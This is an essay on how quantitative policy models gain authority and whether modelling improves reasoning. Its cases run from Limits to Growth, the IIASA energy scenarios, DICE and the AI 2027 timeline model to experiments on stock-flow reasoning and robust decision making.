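Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, an international group. Their stock-and-flow model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. Population and industry grow through reinforcing loops, as people have children and factories produce the means to build more factories. Hunger, pollution and the rising cost of extracting scarce resources slow this growth, but with delays, so it can overshoot what the planet can support. In the standard run, industry and population decline during the twenty-first century. If the world starts with twice the resources, pollution causes the decline instead. The team presented these results as general patterns, not dated forecasts.

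The economist William Nordhaus attacked World3's predecessor, Jay Forrester's World2, in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He complained that Forrester had not checked the model's relations against data and had left out technological progress, and he showed that the results were sensitive to such choices. Forrester and his colleagues replied that Nordhaus had compared single relations in the model with data in which several causes varied at once. Sam Cole and colleagues at the University of Sussex examined World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973) and found that steady improvements in recycling, resource discovery and pollution control could put off the collapse.

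These improvements can greatly extend how long a resource lasts. Suppose the world has enough of a metal to last 250 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, the metal runs out after about 71 years. If better technology cuts that growth to 1%, it lasts about 125 years. If technology makes use fall by 1% a year, the metal never runs out. Some World3 runs included better technology, but mostly as large one-off gains, and the runs could not show whether gains would continue indefinitely.

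Later comparisons with data have been more favorable to the model than its early critics were. Graham Turner (2008) found that the years from 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run well. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, found the closest fit with two other scenarios. Pollution causes a collapse in one, while rapid technological progress prevents a collapse in the other. These scenarios diverge mainly after 2020, so nearly fifty years of data could not show which was right. Arjuna Nebel and colleagues refitted World3 to recent data in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). In the refitted model, growth is still followed by decline, though most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. But refitting changes the parameter values and keeps the equations that produce the decline, so those equations will not really be tested until the time when the model projects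 that growth will stop.

*The Limits to Growth* sold millions of copies, and much of the publicity stressed that its conclusions came from a computer. The full technical account appeared only in 1974, so for two years most readers had no practical way to check the conclusions. Opponents also misused the book by claiming it had predicted that oil would run out before 2000. The table they cited only showed how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing and nobody found more.

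### The IIASA energy study

In 1973, after the first oil shock, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) began to study the world's energy future. The institute brought together scientists from East and West. The study cost about $6.5 million and took more than seven years. Its final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), described how energy supply might develop up to 2030 with high and low economic growth. The study's leaders drew what they called "robust" conclusions from these scenarios, one of which implied building a nuclear power plant every few days for fifty years.

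The study used three computer models. One estimated demand, another found the cheapest way to meet it within set limits, and the third calculated the economic consequences. The published diagram showed these consequences feeding back into demand until all three models agreed. Bill Keepin came to the institute in 1981 to work on the models and ended up investigating them. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he reported that the feedback from the economic model existed only "in theory", and that he could reproduce the main supply results with a hand calculator.

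Keepin's method is easiest to follow for oil in the region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan and Australia. In the study's input data, the region's oil fell into three cost classes, with one ceiling on annual extraction and another on imports. Keepin assumed that producers would extract the cheapest oil as fast as the ceiling allowed until it ran out, then move to the next class, and that imports would always equal their ceiling. His curves almost exactly matched the models' output. He got similar matches for gas, coal and uranium, with only small differences in most cases. His starting assumptions included figures described in the study as "guesstimates". *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984) again concluded that several main results were inputs that had passed through the models unchanged.

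The results that did depend on calculation could be fragile, because the supply model selected the cheapest option, however small the difference. Conventional nuclear reactors initially cost $136 per kilowatt-year of electricity, and fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use, cost $143. In one scenario, cheap uranium ran out in 2005 and the cost of conventional reactors rose to $146. Breeders were then 2% cheaper, so the model added them at the maximum rate allowed and phased out conventional reactors. Keepin also calculated that in the low-growth scenario for North America, a 16% rise in nuclear costs, together with a 7% higher limit on coal, would reduce nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 from 77% to zero.

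Wolf Häfele, who had led the study, and Hans-Holger Rogner argued in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* (1984) that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which was to keep the scenarios consistent and not to forecast. They said the supply curve looked obvious only after someone had worked out details such as how much coal Europe's harbours could handle. They also found that Keepin, in raising the total amount of coal over fifty years by 7%, had mistakenly raised the limit for 2030 by almost 40%. When they ran the model with a true 7% increase, nuclear power did not disappear.

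Their own figures still support Keepin's main point. In the rerun, nuclear output in 2030 fell from 491 to 160 gigawatts, a drop of about two-thirds. By 1982, electricity from both coal and nuclear plants already cost more than twice what the study had assumed, a far larger change than 16%. A result that changes this much is not robust, even if it changes less than Keepin claimed.

Brian Wynne, who studied how science is used in policy, was more interested in the authority that people gave the models. Colleagues told Keepin that everyone in the field already knew how little such models did. *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (Wynne, 1983) found that the study's own publications contradicted this claim. *The institutional context of science, models, and policy* (Wynne, 1984) added that the inconsistencies had confused outsiders, even other modellers, about how much the models mattered.

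Wynne objected that the study's biases went through the analysis almost uncorrected and that its leaders then claimed to have kept bias out. He did not consider those biases less legitimate than anyone else's. The leaders said they were establishing the "factual basis" of the energy problem, so anyone who preferred small local sources to large power plants seemed to be arguing with facts. Häfele and Rogner themselves wrote that the old controversy between "soft" and "hard" energy paths was the heart of the issue. They thought it wrong to expect poor countries to live on a small fraction of the energy North Americans used. That is a serious moral argument, and people could have debated it more easily if the study had presented it as one.

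In *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992*, Leo Schrattenholzer (1992), a former member of the modelling team, found that the low-growth scenario had followed actual energy demand closely up to 1990. Its totals for later years were also in line with other researchers' projections from the early 1990s. It differed most from those projections on nuclear power, where its figure for 2020 was at least three times their median. Another model at the same institute, which tracked how energy sources had replaced one another in the past, had suggested that nuclear power was growing faster than any precedent could support. Keepin had taken demand as given and criticised only the supply side, so the accuracy of the demand figures does not answer his criticism.

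### Putting a price on climate damage

Nordhaus later built the kind of model he had criticised Forrester for building, though with more attention to data. His DICE model is an integrated assessment model, which joins a simple climate model to an economic model. Emissions raise the temperature, a damage function converts the temperature into lost output, and a discount rate converts future losses into today's money. From 2010 the US government used DICE and two similar models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies used this figure to justify regulations.

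The economist Robert Pindyck criticized the damage function most strongly. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he wrote that modellers had made these functions up with no basis in theory or data, and that the models were close to useless for policy. In a later article, he added that the models create an illusion of precision that can fool policymakers.

Two versions of the function show how much depends on its form. In one version of DICE, the share of output lost at T degrees of warming is

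1 − 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²).

The economist Martin Weitzman (2012) proposed adding (T/6.081)^6.754 inside the outer brackets. At two degrees of warming, both versions give a loss of about 1% of output. At six degrees, the original gives a loss of 8% and Weitzman's gives 50%. Nobody has observed an economy with six degrees of warming, so data cannot show which version is better.

Calling the damage function "made up" is too harsh for low temperatures. Nordhaus based it on published studies of damage and added 25% for effects those studies left out. The manual for the 2013 version of DICE also warns that hardly any estimates exist above three degrees. Another defence is that regulators have to use some number. In 2007 a US appeals court rejected fuel-economy rules partly because the regulator had assigned no value to lower emissions, which in effect set the value at zero. John Weyant, a modeller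 at Stanford, has argued that such models are useful for understanding how policies, technologies and emissions interact. That use doesn't require a reliable figure for the cost of a tonne of emissions.

Much of the dispute over the social cost of carbon is about values. At a discount rate of 1.5%, $100 of damage 100 years from now counts as about $23 today, and at 4.5% it counts as about $1.20. In 2010 the US government's central figure was $21 a tonne of carbon dioxide. The first Trump administration used higher discount rates and counted only damage within the United States, which brought the figure below $10. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency used a lower rate and newer research on damage and arrived at about $190. The documents behind these figures disclosed the discount rates, but someone who heard only the figures could not tell that they differed partly because of disagreement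 about how much people in other countries and future generations should count.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. An appendix contained a model of when "superhuman coders" would arrive, meaning AI systems that do an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply. The model forecasts AI's capabilities, which are an input to forecasts of structural harm, but it does not forecast the harm itself.

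A pseudonymous computational physicist examined the model's code. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, mainly criticised the curve for AI's "time horizon". This is the length of the tasks that an AI completes with a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take people. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes, at a success rate of 80%. They gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

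4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. One of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, thought that superhuman coders would need a horizon of six weeks, or about 250 working hours. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, or 29 months. Reaching it from 15 nanoseconds, sixty billion times shorter, would take only about 15 months more. If the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months, the same change would add more than 13 years. When someone tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, which also includes slower curves, the median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

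As titotal acknowledges, a curve can be a fair approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks down. But the choice of curve still has to be justified, and the data could not justify it, because METR's series had only 11 points and titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well. In this simple case of structural uncertainty, one curve gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

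Other problems concerned presentation. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human on them. The simulation used dates the forecasters entered themselves instead of that curve. A widely shared graph of the forecast, on which team members plotted new AI systems, did not come from the model either. titotal first called the RE-Bench passage a falsehood but withdrew the word after finding that a table listed the forecasters' dates.

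Eli Lifland, the model's other main forecaster, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve, but they stood by their main conclusion. In an updated model, the median dates for the arrival of superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25–40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. Lifland said the chance would still be above 10% without the accelerating curve. They argued that forecasters cannot rely on data alone for such a forecast and have to add their own judgement. They also thought theirs was the best published timeline model.

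That is a reasonable defence of using a model to record expert judgement, provided readers know that is what it does. The website called the forecast a "best guess", and the appendix showed another group's median of 2032 alongside the team's. But Lifland accepted that the team had not said prominently in the appendix how much depended on intuitive choices. He was reluctant to add a warning because it might lead outsiders to dismiss a forecast he considered informative, though he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. The distrusted officials Porter describes had a similar reason to present their judgements as calculation.

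People also disagreed about what to do with a flawed model. titotal advised readers to choose plans that would work however AI develops, and not to base life decisions on a "shoddy" toy model. An AI governance worker who admired the critique replied that such plans may not exist. They argued that the best career or policy for a world with very powerful AI in three years may be a poor one if that AI takes thirty, and that doing nothing also carries risk. Good models take years to build, and by then it may be too late to act.

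People have to act on some estimate, but that doesn't mean the AI 2027 model improves the estimate. The model's detailed curve adds little to a plan that makes sense whenever there is a serious chance of powerful AI within ten years, and the model is too uncertain to support a plan that makes sense only if AI arrives in 2027 rather than 2032.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of its other predictions were on track. If progress continued at that rate, the superhuman coder would arrive about a year after the story's date of March 2027. That is a respectable result for such a bold forecast, but it evaluates only the story's predictions. One year of progress cannot show whether the horizon follows the accelerating curve or a slower one.

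### When published code helps

The usual answer to critics of modelling is that unaided judgement also rests on a model, one that nobody can inspect. Pindyck, for instance, suggested replacing climate-economy models with a survey of experts on how likely very bad outcomes are. The experts would still have to reason from warming to damage, but they would do it in their heads. By contrast, Keepin could find the weaknesses in the energy study because the institute had published a 570-page volume of its data. Dennis Meadows had criticised the same models in 1981 without that detail. Similarly, titotal could check the 300 or so lines of code behind the AI 2027 forecast.

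But publishing a model helps only if someone checks it before people rely on it. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that economies with very high public debt grew much more slowly. Politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts for three years before Reinhart and Rogoff shared their spreadsheet with a graduate student, Thomas Herndon, in 2013. He found that a formula had left out several countries. He and two colleagues calculated that average growth in the high-debt group was 2.2%, not −0.1%. Most of the difference came from which years Reinhart and Rogoff had included and how they had weighted countries.

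The defence is weakest when readers see only the headline number. Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks, and very few of them can have read the code. Checking the code also can't reveal a fault in a graph that someone drew separately. When forecasters type in a date or a rate of 10%, a critic can find the number in the code but not the reason for it.

Modelling can also make a hunch more persuasive without making it more likely to be right. If a minister says she thinks doctors will lose their skills by 2035, her listeners will probably treat this as an opinion. If she cites a simulation that uses the same opinion as an input, some of them will trust the claim more. This unearned confidence has to be weighed against the gain in openness.

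### Signs of legitimation in a model of AI harm

Suppose a health ministry publishes a model to support a rule that doctors must read a fifth of their scans without AI. A reader can start by comparing the model's inputs with its headline result, as Keepin did. If officials entered the one-fifth figure as a limit, the model can't be evidence for it.

If the model does calculate the figure, the reader should check what happens when the input that specialists dispute most is changed. For skill loss, that might be how much doctors learn from checking the AI's reports. Modellers who are trying to find something out will usually have run this test already and will report the result even if it is awkward. A test that doesn't vary the disputed input is a bad sign. The IIASA study tested a doubling of all electricity costs, which left the order of the technologies unchanged and so missed the weakness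 that Keepin found.

Wynne's method of comparing what people say to different audiences needs no mathematics. If officials call the model scientific proof in a press release but "illustrative" when a critic finds a mistake, they are claiming an authority they are not prepared to defend. The reader can also check whose losses the model counts and whether those people had any say in it. A ministry that asked radiologists what happens during an outage, and changed the model because of their answers, has probably used the model to learn something.

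Another good sign is that the model changed its builders' minds. Kokotajlo moved his own forecast back to 2028, largely because of the AI 2027 modelling, which is some evidence of honest inquiry even though the model had serious faults. But honest modelling may also confirm what its builders expected, so it is worth asking the ministry when it chose the rule and which result would have changed its choice. If it announced the rule before commissioning the model, the reader should look for other evidence that the rule will work.

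## Whether modelling improves reasoning and decisions

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model, even if they haven't written it down. In Epstein's view, people can only choose whether to make their models explicit. For example, a minister who rejects the ministry's model of how AI will affect doctors' skills still has to imagine those effects, and so relies on an unwritten model of her own.

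Epstein, who builds agent-based models, lists sixteen reasons for modelling other than prediction. A model can explain events without predicting when they will happen, as plate tectonics does with earthquakes. It can also show which data to collect, put bounds on what is plausible and reveal which uncertainties matter most. Epstein accepts that policymakers will always need judgement, but thinks models can "discipline the dialogue about options" by showing what each assumption leads to.

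### Assumptions that others can check

Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, agrees that every decision rests on a model and adds that all of them are wrong, including his own. He teaches system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and feedback, at MIT. One of his examples shows what a critic can find once a modeller has written the assumptions down. In an early version of DICE, Nordhaus's climate-economy model, the carbon dioxide in the air above its pre-industrial level followed the rule

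this year's CO₂ = 0.64 × emissions + 0.9917 × last year's CO₂.

The 0.64 means that 36% of emissions never build up in the air in the model. In reality, plants and the surface of the ocean absorb that carbon, but they gradually fill up and return some of it. The model had no place to store the carbon, so it left it out and understated the harm from a given amount of emissions.

Nordhaus's earlier model passed peer review even though it didn't keep track of the carbon, an error his later model corrects. Sterman complains that modellers skip many important tests, and that the most important assumptions are usually ones nobody thought to write down.

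The defence that modelling improves reasoning and decisions has to be tested as three separate claims. The first is that people who reason without a model make mistakes that one would have prevented. The second is that people who have worked with a model reason better afterwards than people who spent the same time on the same evidence without one. The third is that their decisions also turn out better, which is the hardest to show because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had decided differently.

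### How people reason about accumulation

The strongest evidence is on unaided reasoning. In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 students on a graduate course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. All had studied calculus. About 95% could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44% could say when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest.

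Finding the fullest minute takes no arithmetic. The number of people inside rises while more people enter than leave, so it peaks where the two lines cross. The most common mistake was to pick the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, in which people assume that a stock has the same shape as the flow that fills it.

The researchers then tried to make the problem easier. Other students on the course did no better with a simpler graph, and replacing the graph with a table or text didn't help either. In another test, 47 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University were given the same data in a story about a store, a bathtub or two moving cars. Only about a quarter answered the questions about the stock correctly, and the choice of story made no clear difference.

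Incentives didn't improve first attempts either. At George Mason University, 32 students could leave as soon as all their answers were right, instead of staying for an hour. On their first attempt, 16% found the fullest minute and 13% the emptiest, no better than students without the incentive. The experimenter then marked the wrong answers and let them try again. The totals rose to 28% and 25% after the second attempt, and eventually reached 81% and 84% after repeated attempts. Some of this improvement may have been guesswork, since a student who has ruled out several minutes has fewer left to try.

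Another group of 37 students had an even simpler task. A store starts empty, and every minute ten people enter and five leave. The students had to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Nearly half got it wrong, mostly by writing 5 every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25.

Later researchers have disputed what such results mean. In *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* (2012), Fischer and Degen gave 277 people of varied ages and backgrounds several versions of these problems. They reported that about 80% answered correctly when the problem was purely verbal, and attributed most of the failure to the earlier format. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier, in *Using pictograms improves the understanding of Stock-Flow Systems*, also improved performance by changing how they displayed the flows. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance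 of behavioral operational research*, found that different wording and graphs could give opposite results.

These findings suggest that many people can probably understand accumulation, but that some presentations mislead them. This weakens the case for elaborate models, since a better chart might prevent the same mistake with less work. The problem remains, though, because officials often see recruitment and spending as line graphs of flows, much like the graph in the original task. Modellers' readers may also misunderstand a good simulation if it comes with a bad graph.

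### Ten thousand specialists

Suppose a country has 10,000 specialists. Each year 5% of them leave and 500 new ones enter, so the total stays the same. Students then hear that AI will soon do the work, and the number of entrants falls to 300. After t years, the number of specialists is

6,000 + 4,000 × 0.95ᵗ.

The total falls slowly towards 6,000, the level at which the 5% who leave each year equal the 300 who join. After one year, the number of entrants is down by 40%, but the number of specialists is down by only 2%, to 9,800. After ten years there are about 8,395 specialists, and the number is still falling even though recruitment has been constant throughout.

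If the ministry now restores recruitment to 500 a year, the shortfall of 1,605 specialists will shrink by only 5% a year. Ten years later there will be about 9,039 specialists, so 60% of the shortfall will remain. Someone who relies on the correlation heuristic will instead expect the number of specialists to return to normal along with recruitment. To get back to 10,000 within ten years, the country would have to recruit about 620 people a year, more than it ever has, and it would have fewer specialists to train them.

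Most people would probably guess the right direction at each stage. They are more likely to overlook the delay in noticing the damage and in repairing it. A minister who watches only the total sees almost no sign of the damage in the first year, when changing course would be easiest. The calculation assumes that the share who leave stays at 5%, but it otherwise requires no theory of how society works. It is therefore a better argument for simple stock-and-flow models than for detailed simulations.

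### What groups gain from building a model

The mistakes that a model would prevent are a reason to use one, but they do not show that people learn from modelling. Much of the evidence on whether people learn comes from *group model building*, in which a facilitator helps the people who face a problem to draw a causal map or build a stock-and-flow model of it together.

*Group Model Building Effectiveness* (Etiënne Rouwette and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 107 cases of group model building. The outcomes included participants' insight and commitment, communication and consensus within the group, and whether the organisation acted on the conclusions. Most cases reported good results, but most were accounts of single projects with no comparison group, often written by the people who had run them. Modellers also have little reason to publish a workshop that went badly.

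By the time Rodney Scott and colleagues wrote *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building* (2016), there were at least 45 quantitative studies of the method. Some were controlled experiments, while others compared people before and after a workshop or only observed them. The paper found some evidence that it led to better communication and more consensus than ordinary facilitation. Nobody had compared it with other structured ways of working through a problem, and Scott and colleagues asked for more objective measures to supplement surveys.

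Consensus is weak evidence of better reasoning. The hospital's managers might all agree that failures lead to retraining, when the hospital actually responds to failures by giving the AI more scans. Rouwette and colleagues titled a later study *Modeling as Persuasion* (2011), and a workshop can persuade people of something false. When a workshop does help, the model may not be the reason. *Taking stock of behavioural OR* (Franco, Hämäläinen and Rouwette, 2021) defines an intervention as a designed system in which people engage with methods, processes and tools. If an intervention works, the cause may be the facilitator or two days of uninterrupted discussion.

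Participants' own reports of insight deserve particular caution. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to explain step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. A manager who says after a workshop that she now understands skill loss may therefore be wrong, and a questionnaire at the end of the workshop can't show whether she is. To test her understanding, researchers would have to give her a new problem to solve, preferably some months later.

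The same experiment supports part of Epstein's defence, because people discovered gaps in their knowledge when they had to explain what they knew. When Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain how a policy would work, they became less sure that they understood it, and their views became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) repeated the study three times and found the same drop in confidence, but views did not become more moderate. Making beliefs explicit may reduce some overconfidence without changing what people want to do.

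### Learning from simulators

A simulator lets people make decisions and see years of consequences in a few minutes. Sterman thinks this is essential where real experiments are too slow or unethical, because people can't learn without seeing the results of their actions. But according to Cronin and colleagues, earlier studies of complex simulated tasks found that learning was often slow and weak, even with repeated trials, unlimited time and money at stake.

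Erling Moxnes (1998) tested 83 people, mostly fisheries professionals, on a simulated fishery. Each had sole control of the fish stock, with no competitors. They still overinvested in boats by about 60% on average and let the stock fall below its best level. Feedback about the results was not enough to make them manage the fishery well.

Varun Dutt and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2012) had more success with a simpler system. They randomly assigned people to do a written problem about carbon dioxide with or without first using a climate simulator. Those who had used the simulator made fewer mistakes, such as assuming that stable emissions would mean a stable concentration. This is good evidence that a simulator can teach a specific principle. However, the test came straight after a very similar task, so the result shows little about whether people would recognise the same structure in a hospital's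 staffing figures a year later.

Larger programmes often have weaker designs. Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,042 participants in World Climate, a role-playing exercise in which people negotiate emissions cuts and test them in a simulation. Participants knew more about the climate afterwards and felt more urgency, but the study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from the role-play, the discussion or an enthusiastic teacher rather than the simulation.

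### Searching for policies that survive many futures

People can also use models to compare decisions without first agreeing on a forecast. Steven Bankes, then at RAND, proposed this in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). Some models combine established facts into a substitute for the real system. Bankes distinguished these from exploratory models, which researchers run many times to find out what different guesses would imply. Researchers can still use exploratory models when nobody knows enough to build a reliable substitute.

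Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes developed the idea into robust decision making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts first ask the people involved which policies they could adopt, what they are unsure about and what would count as success. They then run each policy through many plausible futures, which can differ in their equations as well as their numbers, and search the results for the conditions under which a promising policy fails. They change the policy to deal with those conditions, compare the trade-offs, and repeat. They aim for a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one.

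Suppose the ministry in the country with 10,000 specialists can admit 300, 400 or 500 people a year for the next twenty years, which would leave it with about 7,434, 8,717 or 10,000 specialists. Depending on how much of the work AI can do by then, the country might need 7,000, 8,500 or 10,000. If the ministry thinks each missing specialist does three times as much harm as a spare one, it can calculate each policy's regret, which is how much more harm it does in each future than the best of the three policies, measured in spare specialists.

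| Entrants a year | Regret if 7,000 needed | Regret if 8,500 needed | Regret if 10,000 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 2,981 | 7,698 |
| 400 | 1,283 | 0 | 3,849 |
| 500 | 2,566 | 1,283 | 0 |

Admitting 400 people is best in the middle future, but admitting 500 has the smallest worst regret when a missing specialist does twice as much harm as a spare one. If a missing specialist did no more harm than a spare one, 400 would have the smallest worst regret. So two officials who disagree about recruitment may have the same expectations about AI and differ only in how much they fear a shortage. They can discuss that difference openly, which is the sort of disciplined dialogue Epstein had in mind.

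In one well-documented application, David Groves, Lempert and colleagues at RAND tested the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in a dry, fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They tested the plan in 200 futures with different climates, costs and other conditions. The plan tended to become too expensive when three things happened together: rainfall declined a lot, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Plans that saved more water early, and that the agency could expand if conditions worsened, failed in fewer futures.

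This gave the agency specific warning signs and responses to them, without requiring anyone to agree on how likely a dry future was. But the improvement occurred in the model, and no second agency faced the same weather without the analysis, so nobody can tell how much real money or water the analysis saved.

In a controlled experiment, Min Gong and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery, using a tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. People who saw scenarios more often chose policies that worked across the whole range of possibilities, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. The experiment couldn't show whether these choices would be better in real decisions, because that depends on how bad and how likely the worst cases are.

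### Futures that nobody thought of

Running a model 200,000 times instead of 200 doesn't add a possibility that its builders never imagined. In the specialists example, the country can still train 500 people a year in every future. If hospitals closed their training departments because AI did the routine work, the policy with the smallest worst regret would be impossible to carry out. More runs could even mislead people, because "it succeeded in 95% of futures" sounds like a probability. The figure is only a share of the cases the analysts chose to run, and they could raise it by adding easy ones.

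Unaided planners miss possibilities too, and a written list of possible futures at least gives critics something to add to. If a radiologist points out that training departments might close, the analysts can add that to the list and check whether the policy would still work. They can also assume that the policy has failed and ask people with different experience how that could have happened.

For changes that nobody has thought of, the method can at best favour policies that are easy to reverse and that keep skills or institutions that might be useful for unforeseen reasons. But that advice comes from a general expectation of surprise, and the model runs add little to it.

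### Trying it on AI's structural harms

No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these methods improves reasoning about AI's structural harms. The closest work is probably on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition between AI developers and states. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes patterns from 43 games, based on the facilitators' experience. It does not compare players' reasoning with a control group's.

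Most other work is at an earlier stage. In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, who wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit and colleagues, published a list of research projects he wanted others to take on. The list included formal models of why institutions such as property rights are stable, simulations with hundreds of AI agents, and measures of human influence. He thought even small parts of the measurement work would be valuable.

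In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call risk modelling for advanced AI "still in its infancy". They find that public scenarios tend to concentrate on one area, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and seldom cover every step from hazard to harm. They also argue that modelling is part of the reason why industries such as nuclear power and aviation became safer. That is plausible, but those industries also introduced better equipment, training and rules, so their record doesn't show how much modelling contributed. Because they can test components and learn from near misses, their record also doesn't show whether modelling would help as much with harms that don't come from a faulty component.

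A useful trial could start with hospital managers, who already have to decide how much to delegate to AI. Researchers would randomly assign groups of managers to discuss the same evidence with or without a simulator that models skill and delegation. Both sets of groups would need the same amount of time and equally good facilitators. Otherwise, any benefit could come from a better-run meeting rather than from the simulator.

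The main outcome should be performance on new problems several months later. Managers might have to spot a missing feedback in another profession, say which measure would reveal a decline earliest, or work out how long a shortage would last after recruitment recovered. The markers shouldn't know which group each manager was in. The trial should also measure overconfidence. Researchers could plant a serious error in the simulator for some groups and see whether its users noticed it or trusted the result because it came from a computer.

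Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If everyone worked alone, researchers would need about 170 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 65% in the share who answer a question correctly. Members of a group influence one another, so each adds less information. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.1 between members' results, each condition would need about 36 groups.

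Finding out whether better reasoning leads to better decisions would take longer. Researchers could randomly offer the simulator to some radiology departments, then test how well doctors in all the departments perform without AI two or three years later. They can't run the same experiment on gradual disempowerment, because there is only one world economy and no second one to compare it with. They could still test whether officials who had used a model noticed more of the relevant feedback loops, or chose policies that were easier to reverse.
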